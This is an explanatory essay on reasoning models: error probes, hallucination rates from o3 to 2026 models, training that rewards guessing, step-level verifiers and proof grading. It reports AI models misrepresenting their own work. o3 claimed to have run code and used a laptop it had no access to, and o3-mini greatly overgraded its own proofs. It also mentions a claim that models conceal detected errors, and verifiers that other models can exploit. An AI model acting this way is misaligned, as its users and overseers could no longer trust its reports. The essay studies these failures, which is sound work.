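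In one of the errors, the model correctly added 5 and 9 in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), then wrote "7 × 14 = 98" when it should have added 7 to 14 first. A fact-checker would have accepted this step, since 7 × 14 is 98, but the classifier flagged it. Zhao and colleagues traced the error to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched that feature off, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed a second error by boosting a feature, but two repairs don't establish that the approach works generally.

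Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether a whole chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for one small model. For four other models, tested on fresh problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For the first model, a probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, while a simple classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.59. The model rated its own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

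A probe that predicts a mistake before the model has made it may be picking up how hard the problem is, so Yuan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. They checked for this by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and wrong attempts did tend to get higher error scores. But another of their experiments suggests that the effect is weak. When they used the probe to pick one of twelve attempts at each problem, 62% of the picks were correct, against 75% for taking the most common answer and 88% for a perfect choice. A probe that mostly measures difficulty would be of little use for picking an attempt, because difficulty is the same for every attempt at a problem.

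Attempts to use the probe's signal to repair reasoning also failed. Moving activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and blending in activations from a correct attempt could reduce accuracy to zero.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. On hard mathematics problems, their probe predicted wrong answers from two Qwen3 models with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 or 0.78. Most of what the probe could detect was therefore available from the text alone.

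They also asked whether a probe can find the step where an attempt went wrong. To locate that step, they restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some attempts, the chance of success was reasonable until one step and close to zero afterwards. The probe rated 81% of the larger model's attempts of this kind as more likely correct than not. No single probe located the step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the text and always guessed a point late in it. The labels came from as few as four restarts per point, so some are probably wrong, and better probes may be more accurate.

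A fatal step isn't necessarily invalid, though. A model can take a valid step that leads nowhere, or an invalid one that it later corrects. Subhnil and colleagues also counted a restart as successful if it reached the right answer, even through a bad argument. Their experiment measures whether the model can still succeed, which is easier than measuring whether each step is valid.

Missing knowledge is also hard to detect in long chains of thought. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested existing detectors on reasoning models' answers about internet technical standards. The best was 79% accurate but needed days of computing, while the others had AUROC scores below 0.55.

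### When a circuit counts as an inference

Better tools could remove many of these limitations, but they wouldn't provide a criterion for inference. Suppose someone traces the morphine argument and finds that features for "unsafe with alcohol" activate features for "benzodiazepine", which make the model write that word. The graph would look much like the one for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and suppressing the middle features would change the answer in both cases. But the Dallas inference is valid because a city belongs to one state and a state has one capital, while the morphine inference is invalid because drugs that are unsafe with alcohol belong to many classes. The graph can't show this difference because its arrows represent only influence, which can be as strong for a bad reason as for a good one.

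For deduction, a researcher can write down the claims that the traced features seem to represent and use logic to check whether the conclusion follows from them. Combining tracing with logic could distinguish a model that inferred the diazepam conclusion from one that recited it, which neither logic nor the text can do alone. This depends on labelling the features correctly, and the labels are rough.

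Whether the traced process counts as inference depends on the definition. Haiku's addition lacks process validity under the rules for carrying digits. It might have process validity under a rule that describes the two paths, but one path is an estimate, and Lawrence and Maasch don't allow a system to apply a rule approximately. The Dallas case is a good candidate for inference on Siegel's view. If California had only called up associated words, "Los Angeles" would have been as likely as "Sacramento", so the model seems to have responded to the information that the prompt asked for. The taking condition is harder to apply, because a graph can show that one representation caused another but not whether the model took the first to support the second.

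Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with another patient, a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from a blocked artery. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from his symptoms, and they couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses or responding to the more alarming one. A more complete graph would help show which symptoms mattered, but they would still have to decide what a model must do to count as weighing two diagnoses.

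## Do models that reason at length hallucinate more?

A well-known unexplained hallucination result comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April 2025. It compared two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with an older one, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models know less. But o3 was supposed to be better than o1, and OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to understand why it hallucinated more.

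The result surprised people because OpenAI had said that training teaches reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. But the result doesn't show that reasoning causes hallucination, since all three models reason at length. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 19% on the same test according to Techzine, between the rates for o1 and o3.

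### What "more claims" accounts for

OpenAI's partial explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. The accuracy scores fit this. If the hallucination rates are shares of all the questions, as the accuracy scores are, the remaining share is the questions a model didn't answer.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
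| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Not answered | 37% | 8% | 16% |

On this reading, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. The difference of 29 points consists of 12 points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. (OpenAI didn't say what its rates are percentages of. If they are percentages of attempted answers, o3 attempted 88% and o1 56%, so the conclusion is much the same.)

A version of o1 that was simply more willing to guess could have produced o3's scores. It would give its old answers to the 63% of questions it already attempted, then answer another 29% of the questions and get about two fifths of those right. But o3 may instead have learned some facts that o1 didn't know and lost others. Telling which happened would require results for each question, and Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

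Whether o3 is worse than o1 depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $L$, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. The two models tie when

$$47 - 16L = 59 - 33L,$$

which gives $L \approx 0.7$. With a smaller penalty o3 does better, and with a larger one o1 does.

So "more claims" can account for the higher rate, but it leaves open why o3 makes more claims.

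### Three ways to calculate the rate

Comparisons between models are often confusing because "hallucination rate" can mean at least three things. Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the numbers of questions a model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer.

$$\text{per question} = \frac{w}{c+w+a} \qquad \text{per attempt} = \frac{w}{c+w} \qquad \text{per miss} = \frac{w}{w+a}$$

A miss here is any question the model doesn't get right. The rate per attempt helps someone who has received an answer judge how far to trust it. The rate per miss is closer to a measure of honesty about ignorance, since it shows how often the model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

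On PersonQA, o4-mini answers a larger share of all questions wrongly than o3 does (48% against 33%), and a larger share of the questions it attempts (57% against 36%). If a miss is either a wrong answer or a declined question, o3 misses fewer questions, but more of its misses are wrong answers (80% against 75%).

The rates per question and per attempt can also rank models differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table adds o3's result from its system card.

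| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini gives about half as many wrong answers per question as o3 because it often declines to answer. But it has much less knowledge than o3, so the answers it does give are slightly more likely to be wrong.

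### Training and factual recall

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in how developers train reasoning models. They compared twelve reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, usually the models they were built from, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions. Some of the reasoning models had learned from examples of long chains of thought and then gone through reinforcement learning, while others had gone through only one of these stages. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models of each kind, before and after the switch to reasoning.

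| Training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
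| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both examples and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three with only reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and the five with only examples got worse on average. But Yao and colleagues didn't train any of these models, so other differences could be responsible. For example, developers refine a flagship like DeepSeek-R1 for release, but mostly use models with only reinforcement learning as an intermediate step.

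Qwen3-32B offers the fairest comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Reasoning made it slightly more accurate, so thinking at length doesn't in itself damage recall, though it doesn't help much either. Written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more with competition mathematics, where the model can use each step in the next one. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

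More thinking can still change which questions a model attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng (2025) made reasoning models think for longer about factual questions. Accuracy didn't consistently improve. Some models hallucinated less, mainly because they abstained more often. Others attempted questions they had previously declined, and got many of them wrong. Models still did better with reasoning on than off.

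Yao and colleagues also identified two behaviors that they found only in reasoning models. In flaw repetition, a model repeats the same mistaken reasoning in different words. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one in the chain of thought. For example, when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, one model hesitantly settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought but answered "Fred Hager". (Yao and colleagues give Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.) Both behaviors were more common in models that had only one training stage. Even in those models, the two combined appeared in less than a quarter of the wrong answers, so most errors must have had other causes.

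Their evidence on calibration is mixed. They asked each model the same question ten times and compared how often it gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For Qwen3-14B, which had learned only from examples, the average gap grew from 0.110 to 0.183, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. So training can make a model's confidence a less reliable sign that its answer is right without making the model much less accurate. This matters if the model is supposed to use its confidence to decide when to abstain.

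They then claim that the models with only one stage also partly lost the information about uncertainty from their activations. The numbers don't support this. Nine of the ten scores they report for their probes match the same models' accuracy on TriviaQA to one decimal place. One score is 15.5% on a yes-or-no task, where reversing the probe's verdicts would score 84.5%. The table probably contains a mistake.

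Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to understand o3. They counted a model as hallucinating if it gave no answer because it repeated itself until it ran out of room. By this standard o3 hallucinates less than o1, because its accuracy was higher on both of OpenAI's tests. Their results therefore can't explain why o3 made so many more false claims than o1.

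### Rewards for answering

Explaining o3's hallucinations requires knowing what makes a reasoning model stop abstaining. Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, because rewarding correct final answers encourages guessing, just as accuracy scores do.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run computer code when it had no means of running any. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Soon after o3 came out, Neil Chowdhury of Transluce told TechCrunch that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series might amplify problems that standard training usually reduces but doesn't remove.

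Transluce had several more specific hypotheses. One was the reward for guessing. Another was that training with tools might encourage a model to act as if it had tools when it didn't. A third was that OpenAI's software discards the chain of thought after each reply. When a user asks o3 how it got its previous answer, the model can no longer see its reasoning and may invent an account of it. That would be confabulation in almost exactly the clinical sense. This third hypothesis explains the laptop example well but not PersonQA, which consists of factual questions rather than questions about what the model did earlier. Of the three, only the reward for guessing applies naturally to both.

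Experiments on other models support this. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao (2025) made mathematics problems unanswerable, for instance by removing necessary information. Ordinary reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer these problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems a tenth of the training data reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

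This study is the most useful for the question about inference, because memory doesn't help with a problem that lacks information. The model has to detect that no answer follows from what it has been given, and the morphine argument requires the same judgement. A model that has never been rewarded for answering "this doesn't follow" may supply the missing premise itself.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across a wider range of questions, including those with false premises or no known answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 in *The Character of Confabulation* was an extreme case, since it stopped refusing altogether when reasoning was on.

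### From GPT-5 to late 2026

OpenAI's next models showed that a reasoning model can learn to abstain. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions on SimpleQA, and so gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, though its accuracy was two points lower. The GPT-5 system card also reported a test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search available, in which the share of factual claims that were wrong was 65% lower for the larger GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

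These rates look very low beside the others partly because they are per claim, and partly because the prompts come from ordinary use, whereas the SimpleQA questions are deliberately hard. Aigazine reports OpenAI's later figures as 1.1% of claims for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively, because one response can contain many claims.

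*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced what is probably the most useful current test for comparing models from different companies. The test consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of misses that are wrong answers, counting refusals and partly right answers as misses.

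By this measure, OpenAI's models improved sharply in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra therefore answered more questions correctly, as well as declining some that Sol had answered wrongly.

OpenAI's own test gave very different numbers for Astra, a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had given "barely any details" of this test, not even the number of questions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports the same rate for Google's model, but on a different test, Omniscience, where Astra scored 51%. Someone who saw only the two 4.2% figures would think the models were equally reliable.

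Gemini 4 Carbon's result is impressive because it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it missed at most 55% and gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of the whole test. But a model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate of wrong answers per miss. The next-lowest rate from outside Google, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can do well on this measure by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know.

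Hallucination rates have gone up and down across Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Opus 5's hallucination rate at 50% and attributes the increase to the model answering more often when unsure. Fable 5.1 then repeated o3's pattern on a smaller scale. Readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the rates Artificial Analysis published in September 2026.

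| Omniscience | Right | Rate per miss | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |

Fable 5.1's rates of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so its net score did not change. Anthropic described the same change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and wrong answers.

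Fable 5.2, released in November, broke the pattern. It has the highest net score on the current version of the test, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, roughly half Fable 5.1's share, although the new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. It still gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it missed, because it missed so few.

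Users can choose how much effort Fable 5.2 spends on a question, which also allows a direct test of whether longer reasoning leads to more hallucination.

| Effort setting | Right | Net score | Wrong (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

More effort brought slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones. The published figures are rounded, and all three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so they don't show how reasoning compares with answering immediately. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models hallucinate more the longer they reason. Models can also leave questions unanswered. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong 12.1% of the time on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

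### What is still unexplained

Rewards for guessing explain why a reasoning model might abstain less often, and the experiment with unanswerable mathematics problems shows that changing the training data can reverse much of that decline. These rewards are a better explanation than any OpenAI gave in April 2025, but they don't fully account for the difference between o1 and o3. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, yet o1 left more than a third of the PersonQA questions unanswered. The amount of training, the problems or the rewards must have differed, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for anyone else to find out which. The published results also don't show why Fable 5.1 became more likely to guess, more than a year after researchers had described the problem.

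None of these explanations required a definition of reasoning. Researchers identified reasoning models by how developers had trained them, and measured reasoning by the length of the text or the effort setting. The study of unanswerable problems comes closest to an exception, because it needs a standard for whether the given information determines the answer. Logic already provides that standard for mathematics.

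PersonQA, SimpleQA and Omniscience grade answers to factual questions, not the arguments for them, so they would not detect the mistake in the lorazepam argument. Better rewards won't change this. Reasoning models could be making more bad inferences than ordinary models, or far fewer, without any change in these hallucination rates. To find out, someone would have to grade the steps in the models' arguments.

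## Can reasoning in ordinary language be checked step by step?

Checking an argument step by step requires a verifier, which is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects each step. A verifier needs a standard for a good step, so the lack of an agreed definition of reasoning ought to do the most harm here. The proof assistant Lean has an exact standard, but it applies only to arguments that someone has translated into Lean, and most of what models write is ordinary prose.

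### Why single steps matter

Small error rates add up over a long argument, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

With 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A small improvement in single steps would therefore make long arguments much more reliable.

Real steps aren't independent, though. Models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If a model fixes half of its mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left is $0.995^{100}$, about 61%. Mistakes also come in clusters, because one misread number makes every step that uses it wrong. Suppose 1% of steps are bad on average, but bad steps always come in runs of ten. Then only about a tenth of 100-step arguments contain a run, and the rest have no mistakes.

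The arithmetic also depends on what counts as one step. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers mostly divided solutions into steps by rule of thumb, and instead defines a step as a single use of a basic operation on earlier results. By this definition, getting from $(x+y)^2$ to $x^2+2xy+y^2$ takes three steps: writing out the product, multiplying out and collecting like terms. Most people who know algebra would do it in one. The count depends on which operations someone chooses to treat as basic, just as applying Lawrence and Maasch's definition requires someone to choose the rules first.

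### Mistakes that survive checking

Lu and colleagues studied how well models correct themselves, using questions about internet standards that can be answered from official documents. They planted about three false statements in some of the questions, followed each false claim through the chain of thought, and recorded whether the model adopted, corrected or rejected it. They reported results for the chains that ended in a hallucination.

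| Source of the error | Adopted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the question | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| The model itself, in the same chains | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| The model itself, in questions without planted errors | 46% | 42% | 13% |

The model was much better at rejecting errors in the question than at rejecting its own. Sometimes it recognised a planted statement as false but then made up further claims to support it.

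Because these chains all ended badly, the table probably overstates how often mistakes survive. In chains that ended correctly, the model made far fewer errors (an average of 0.73 per chain, compared with five to seven), but it adopted 74% of them. On these questions it seems to have succeeded by making fewer mistakes rather than by catching more.

Chains that hallucinated without any planted errors also contained about twice as many explicit reflections as correct ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors, and they describe chains in which it does seem to lead the model to accept a false claim. But hard questions would cause more reflection and more errors, so the comparison is weak evidence that reflection causes the errors.

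In a more informative experiment, they corrected hallucinated chains of reasoning partway through, then let the model continue. The model accepted 72% of the edits but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. In many of the others, it kept another false claim or introduced a new one. So even if a verifier finds a bad step, correcting that step may not fix the argument.

### Who decides which steps are good

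Process supervision is training with feedback on each step, and outcome supervision is training with feedback only on the final answer. In the best-known early comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a verifier that estimates the probability that each step is right, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution.

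"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a verifier trained on step labels by having it choose among 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of verifier learned from the same solutions.

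The labels are less clear than these results suggest. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. Everything else was negative, which on a strict reading includes a correct step with a difficult calculation. Elsewhere, Lightman and colleagues allow a neutral label for a poor suggestion that is "technically still valid". The labels therefore combine whether a step follows with whether it was worth taking. For example, "amoxicillin is a sedative or the hospital is on fire" follows from "amoxicillin is a sedative" but makes no progress. *AutoPRM* (2024) combines the two questions differently. Its annotators looked for the first step that was either incorrect or made the right solution unreachable unless the model revised that step.

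Logic can settle whether a deductive step follows, but it offers no rule for deciding whether a step is useful, and labellers don't always agree. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before answering, a leading model audited another model's labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12, little better than chance, for the reasoning in between. The paper attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage adds "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and the disagreement was between models rather than people. Still, two human experts who agree completely about whether a step follows could easily disagree about whether it is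 useful.

Some researchers avoid the problem by taking labels from a program. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses a logic solver to decide whether each step is valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. The labels follow an exact standard, but the trained verifier only approximates it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such a verifier is still a model, so another model can learn to exploit it, and that its judgements are hard to inspect.

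### What a trained verifier can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how much data a verifier needs. Their verifier reads a problem and the steps so far, and answers "yes" or "no" to the latest step. In the simplest case, it learns from solutions that come with the location of the first faulty step, if there is one. Suppose the learner has a finite set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. Then

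$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled solutions are enough to find a verifier that makes mistakes on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new solutions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner just picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate with an error rate above $\epsilon$ has a chance of at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$ of agreeing with all of them, and $m$ is large enough to make it unlikely that any such candidate survives.

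With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, about 1,840 solutions are enough. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula requires more than a trillion solutions. Networks can learn useful verifiers from far less data, but without this guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only solutions like those in the training data. If the verifier rejects a step, a model can keep changing it until the verifier accepts a solution, which may be unlike anything the verifier learned from. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal with two parts. A verifier is sound for a problem if it accepts no faulty solution, however the model arrived at it, and complete if it accepts every correct one. (They warn readers not to confuse these terms with the ones in logic.) A useful verifier has to be at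 least nearly both, because it could be sound just by rejecting everything or complete just by accepting everything.

Learning such a verifier requires a "gold standard reasoner" that supplies correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, it can treat every departure from them as a mistake, and the formula above still applies. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees just one per problem, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm. The learner then accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the data would accept it. It never accepts a faulty solution, but it rejects some correct ones.

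The strictest kind of verifier, which accepts only the next step of a single gold-standard solution, can also be used to find that solution. If the solution has 20 steps and there are 1,000 possible steps at each point, trying every step in turn takes at most 20,000 queries. This works because the verifier rejects valid steps that lead nowhere, so it checks for progress as well as validity.

All of these results assume that the labels or solutions are correct. A valid proof counts as faulty if the gold standard reasoner would never produce it. If labellers had accepted arguments like the lorazepam one, a verifier that learned their standard perfectly would accept them too.

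### Turning a solution into a graph

Zhang and colleagues examine the structure of a solution instead. For each claim, they have a model list the earlier claims it relies on, called its parents. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the claim that uses it gives a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which following the arrows never leads back to the same claim. Suppose a patient takes three 10 mg tablets a day, and the question is how much she takes in a week.

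| Node | Claim | Parents | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each tablet contains 10 mg | None (from the question) | 3 |
| 2 | She takes three tablets a day | None (from the question) | 3 |
| 3 | She takes 30 mg a day | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 4 | She takes 210 mg a week | 3 | None (final answer) |

A graph is "logically closed" if every node except the final answer has at least one arrow leaving it. This graph is closed and the answer is right, so Zhang and colleagues would call it "perfect reasoning". If the model had also stated that she takes 21 tablets a week but never used that fact, the graph would not be closed, even though the statement is true.

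Closure doesn't test whether a node follows from its parents. Zhang and colleagues assume that each step is correct, on the grounds that other tools can catch errors. If node 3 were "She takes 40 mg a day" and the model then miscalculated 40 × 7 as 210, the solution would still count as perfect reasoning. The lorazepam argument, which uses both its premises and reaches a true conclusion, would also count as perfect reasoning.

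On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 64.0% of answers right with its reasoning mode on, but only 35.9% of its solutions were both right and closed. With the mode off, the figures were 52.4% and 17.0%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap between the two rates as a sign that models often search for an answer instead of inferring it, and warn that such answers may be right only by chance.

One of the paper's examples suggests a milder explanation. Gemini correctly found the area of a seven-sided figure in 33 nodes, eight of which were not linked by citations to the answer. Two of the eight stated facts that the model later used without citing them, and four were asides. The other two belonged to a method that the model had almost finished when it switched to using coordinates. A mathematician's rough draft might look much the same, and these flaws don't mean that the model reached the answer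 by a lucky guess. Finding invalid arguments would require a separate check, because the measure only detects untidy ones.

### Grading whole proofs

Competition judges have long graded proofs written in ordinary language. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark each solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged 2 or less. About a year later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so these scores are long out of date, but the mistakes are still instructive.

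Problem 5 illustrates how easily a right answer can come without a proof. It asks for which positive whole numbers $k$ the expression

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive $n$. For $n = 2$ it equals $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which is a whole number only if $k$ is even, so every odd $k$ fails. Trying a few other values of $n$ suggests that every even $k$ works, and this is the correct answer. But the hard part of the problem is to prove it for all $n$. A benchmark that checked only answers would give full marks to a model that stopped after the trials. Petrov and colleagues found that models often generalised from small cases like this, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on Problem 5.

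The judges classified the first error in each failed solution, and faulty logic was the most common kind. In one case, Claude 3.7 showed that one number in a list had to be zero, wrote "Continuing this logic", and concluded that all of them were zero. Other solutions had made-up premises. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges couldn't find. The judges could tell these failures apart without a general definition of reasoning, because they knew what a proof of each problem required.

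Models were much worse at grading. When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Even when given a grading scheme and a correct solution, it awarded points for unjustified steps.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely experts agree when grading proofs in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to the same six problems and inserted errors meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the 48 results from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. On another set of 50 solutions, with errors inserted by a model, experts gave the same grade only 51% of the time but never differed by more than a point. So experts mostly agree on roughly how good a proof is, but disagree on exactly how many points to deduct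 for a gap. A single point can still matter, because a grade of 6 rather than 7 means the proof has a flaw.

Ospanov and colleagues compare graders using a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The experts scored 0.76. The table shows how well four models agreed with the expert grades when given a correct solution and a marking scheme.

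| Model | One attempt | Most common grade in 16 attempts | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In the paper's own method, MABGrader, the model writes a defence of every possible grade, then repeatedly judges how fair these defences are, concentrating on the most promising. It helped most where a model's grades had been too high. In single attempts, every model except DeepSeek's graded over a point too high on average.

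None of the four models Ospanov and colleagues tested scored above 0.53 without the correct solution and the marking scheme. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But a proof of a new theorem never comes with a marking scheme, and Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a marking scheme without a known solution as an open problem.

Outside mathematics, right answers can also come with bad arguments. In *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, Liu, Lu and Wei asked six models 50 multiple-choice questions about books that Chinese pupils read at school. OpenAI's o1 answered 36 correctly, but its displayed reasoning contained a hallucination in 22 of those cases. Errors across the models included misreadings, invented plot details and logical flaws. The test was small, and o1's displayed reasoning isn't its raw chain of thought.

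Two people who labelled a sample of these errors agreed fairly well, with an ordinary kappa of 0.76. DeepSeek-R1 then checked 300 of the human labels and disagreed with 102, but the researchers kept 81 of those after review. The model often confused tentative guesses that fill a gap in the story, such as those marked with "perhaps", with statements that present as fact an event that never happens in the book. People who know the book can usually tell these apart, but a reasonable guess about a character is harder to distinguish from an unsupported one.

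### Subjects with a workable standard

Nwadike and colleagues would judge each step by the standards of its field, and they recommend a mechanical check wherever possible. A program can redo arithmetic, test whether a puzzle solution breaks any constraints, or repeat a model's tool calls to check the reported results. None of these checks requires a general definition of reasoning. Where no such check exists, they would accept grading against a written rubric as weaker evidence.

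Competition mathematics has a workable standard of this weaker kind, since experts using a marking scheme usually give scores within a point of each other. Research mathematics has no marking scheme, but a reader who doubts a step can ask for more detail, and in principle the author can keep adding it until the proof assistant Lean could check the proof.

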